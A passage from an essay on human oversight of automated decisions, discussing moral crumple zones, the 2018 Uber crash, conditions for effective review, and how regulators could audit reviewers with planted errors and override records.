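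In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, while evidence that the human reduces risk remains limited. Its hypothetical example is a hospital whose software diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, compared with 80 percent for its doctors. The software makes ten mistakes per hundred patients, and the doctors' review helps only if they correct more of those mistakes than they introduce among the other 90 diagnoses. If they correct five mistakes but wrongly change six correct diagnoses, accuracy falls to 89 percent, though patients may still trust the result more because a doctor signed it.

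After a failure, the nearest human can take the blame even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The Army board came close to this when it recommended reprimanding the Patriot director, who hadn't realised that the batteries were in automatic mode.

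A clearer example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. According to federal investigators, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

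Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task, and Bainbridge had explained decades earlier that people do such tasks badly. Even an operator who is partly at fault can be a moral crumple zone if her mistake is easier to see than the decisions that made it likely.

### When oversight can work

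One reply to Green is that people sometimes do catch a machine's errors. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied call workers at an American child welfare agency who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had caused the agency's software to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had also spoken to the callers and could read the case records, so they had other information to check a score against.

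Sterz and colleagues turn such differences into the four conditions mentioned earlier, which they call causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Faas and colleagues explain that oversight is effective only if all four hold, so extra training can't make up for a missing override button, and a button doesn't help someone who lacks the evidence to know when to press it. The conditions answer part of Green's critique because they distinguish useful reviewers from nominal ones, but they don't show how often real workplaces could meet all four at an acceptable cost.

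In-Mind calls the AI Act's approach "empirically naïve", but recommends improving oversight rather than abandoning it. An organisation should first decide what the reviewer is for, because someone who looks for errors needs different evidence from someone who explains decisions to patients or hears their objections. A reviewer who rarely improves accuracy may still be worth having if a refused borrower needs a person with the power to reopen the case.

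Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, before a public, democratic review approves it. He doesn't propose simply removing people from the process. His approach rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies, although it could delay tools that would help people. A government could limit the delays by demanding the most evidence for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing a child from a family.

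### How a regulator could test a sign-off

A regulator could check each of the four conditions with records that an organisation can collect:

| Condition | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether rejections take effect, and how often a manager reverses them |
| Epistemic access | What the screen showed, which files the reviewer opened, and how many planted errors they caught |
| Self-control | Whether the catch rate falls late in a shift or when the queue is long |
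| Fitting intentions | Whether pay, targets or rankings punish slow or frequent rejections |

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but the regulator needs to look at the whole distribution and at how long reviewers had before each proposal took effect. Very short times can prove that no real review took place, but long times are much weaker evidence that one did, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A better check is to give reviewers twice as long on a random sample of cases. If they then catch many more errors, the usual time was too short.

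Planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, arrive without warning, and never take effect. The regulator should also count how many sound proposals reviewers reject, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Override records become much more informative when combined with the planted errors. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 real cases in a month and override 500 of them, and independent experts find that 400 of these overrides corrected a genuine error. If c is the share of planted errors the reviewers catch, and they catch real errors at the same rate, the number of real errors they missed is about

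**correct overrides × (1 − c) ÷ c**

| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Estimated real errors | Estimated real errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 100 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,600 |

The override rate is 5 percent in every row. The last estimate is rough because, when reviewers catch only 10 of 100 planted errors, the number of missed errors could plausibly range from about 1,900 to 6,800 by chance alone. That range is still narrow enough to tell a bad review from a good one. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, reviewers miss more errors than the formula estimates.

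A regulator should test a filter that runs before the reviewer sees any options by planting good options in the filter's input, because errors planted on the reviewer's screen can't test it. For example, the regulator could add 50 applications that experts consider strong to an employer's incoming pile and count how many reach the manager. If 35 do, the filter probably passes between 56 and 81 percent of such applications. The regulator could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name to check whether the filter treats groups differently.

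The results should have legal consequences. If a company's reviewers miss nearly all the planted errors, a regulator could refuse to count their sign-off as human involvement. The company would then owe people the notices, explanations and rights of appeal that apply to an automated decision. It could keep its reviewers, but their sign-off would no longer exempt it from those duties.
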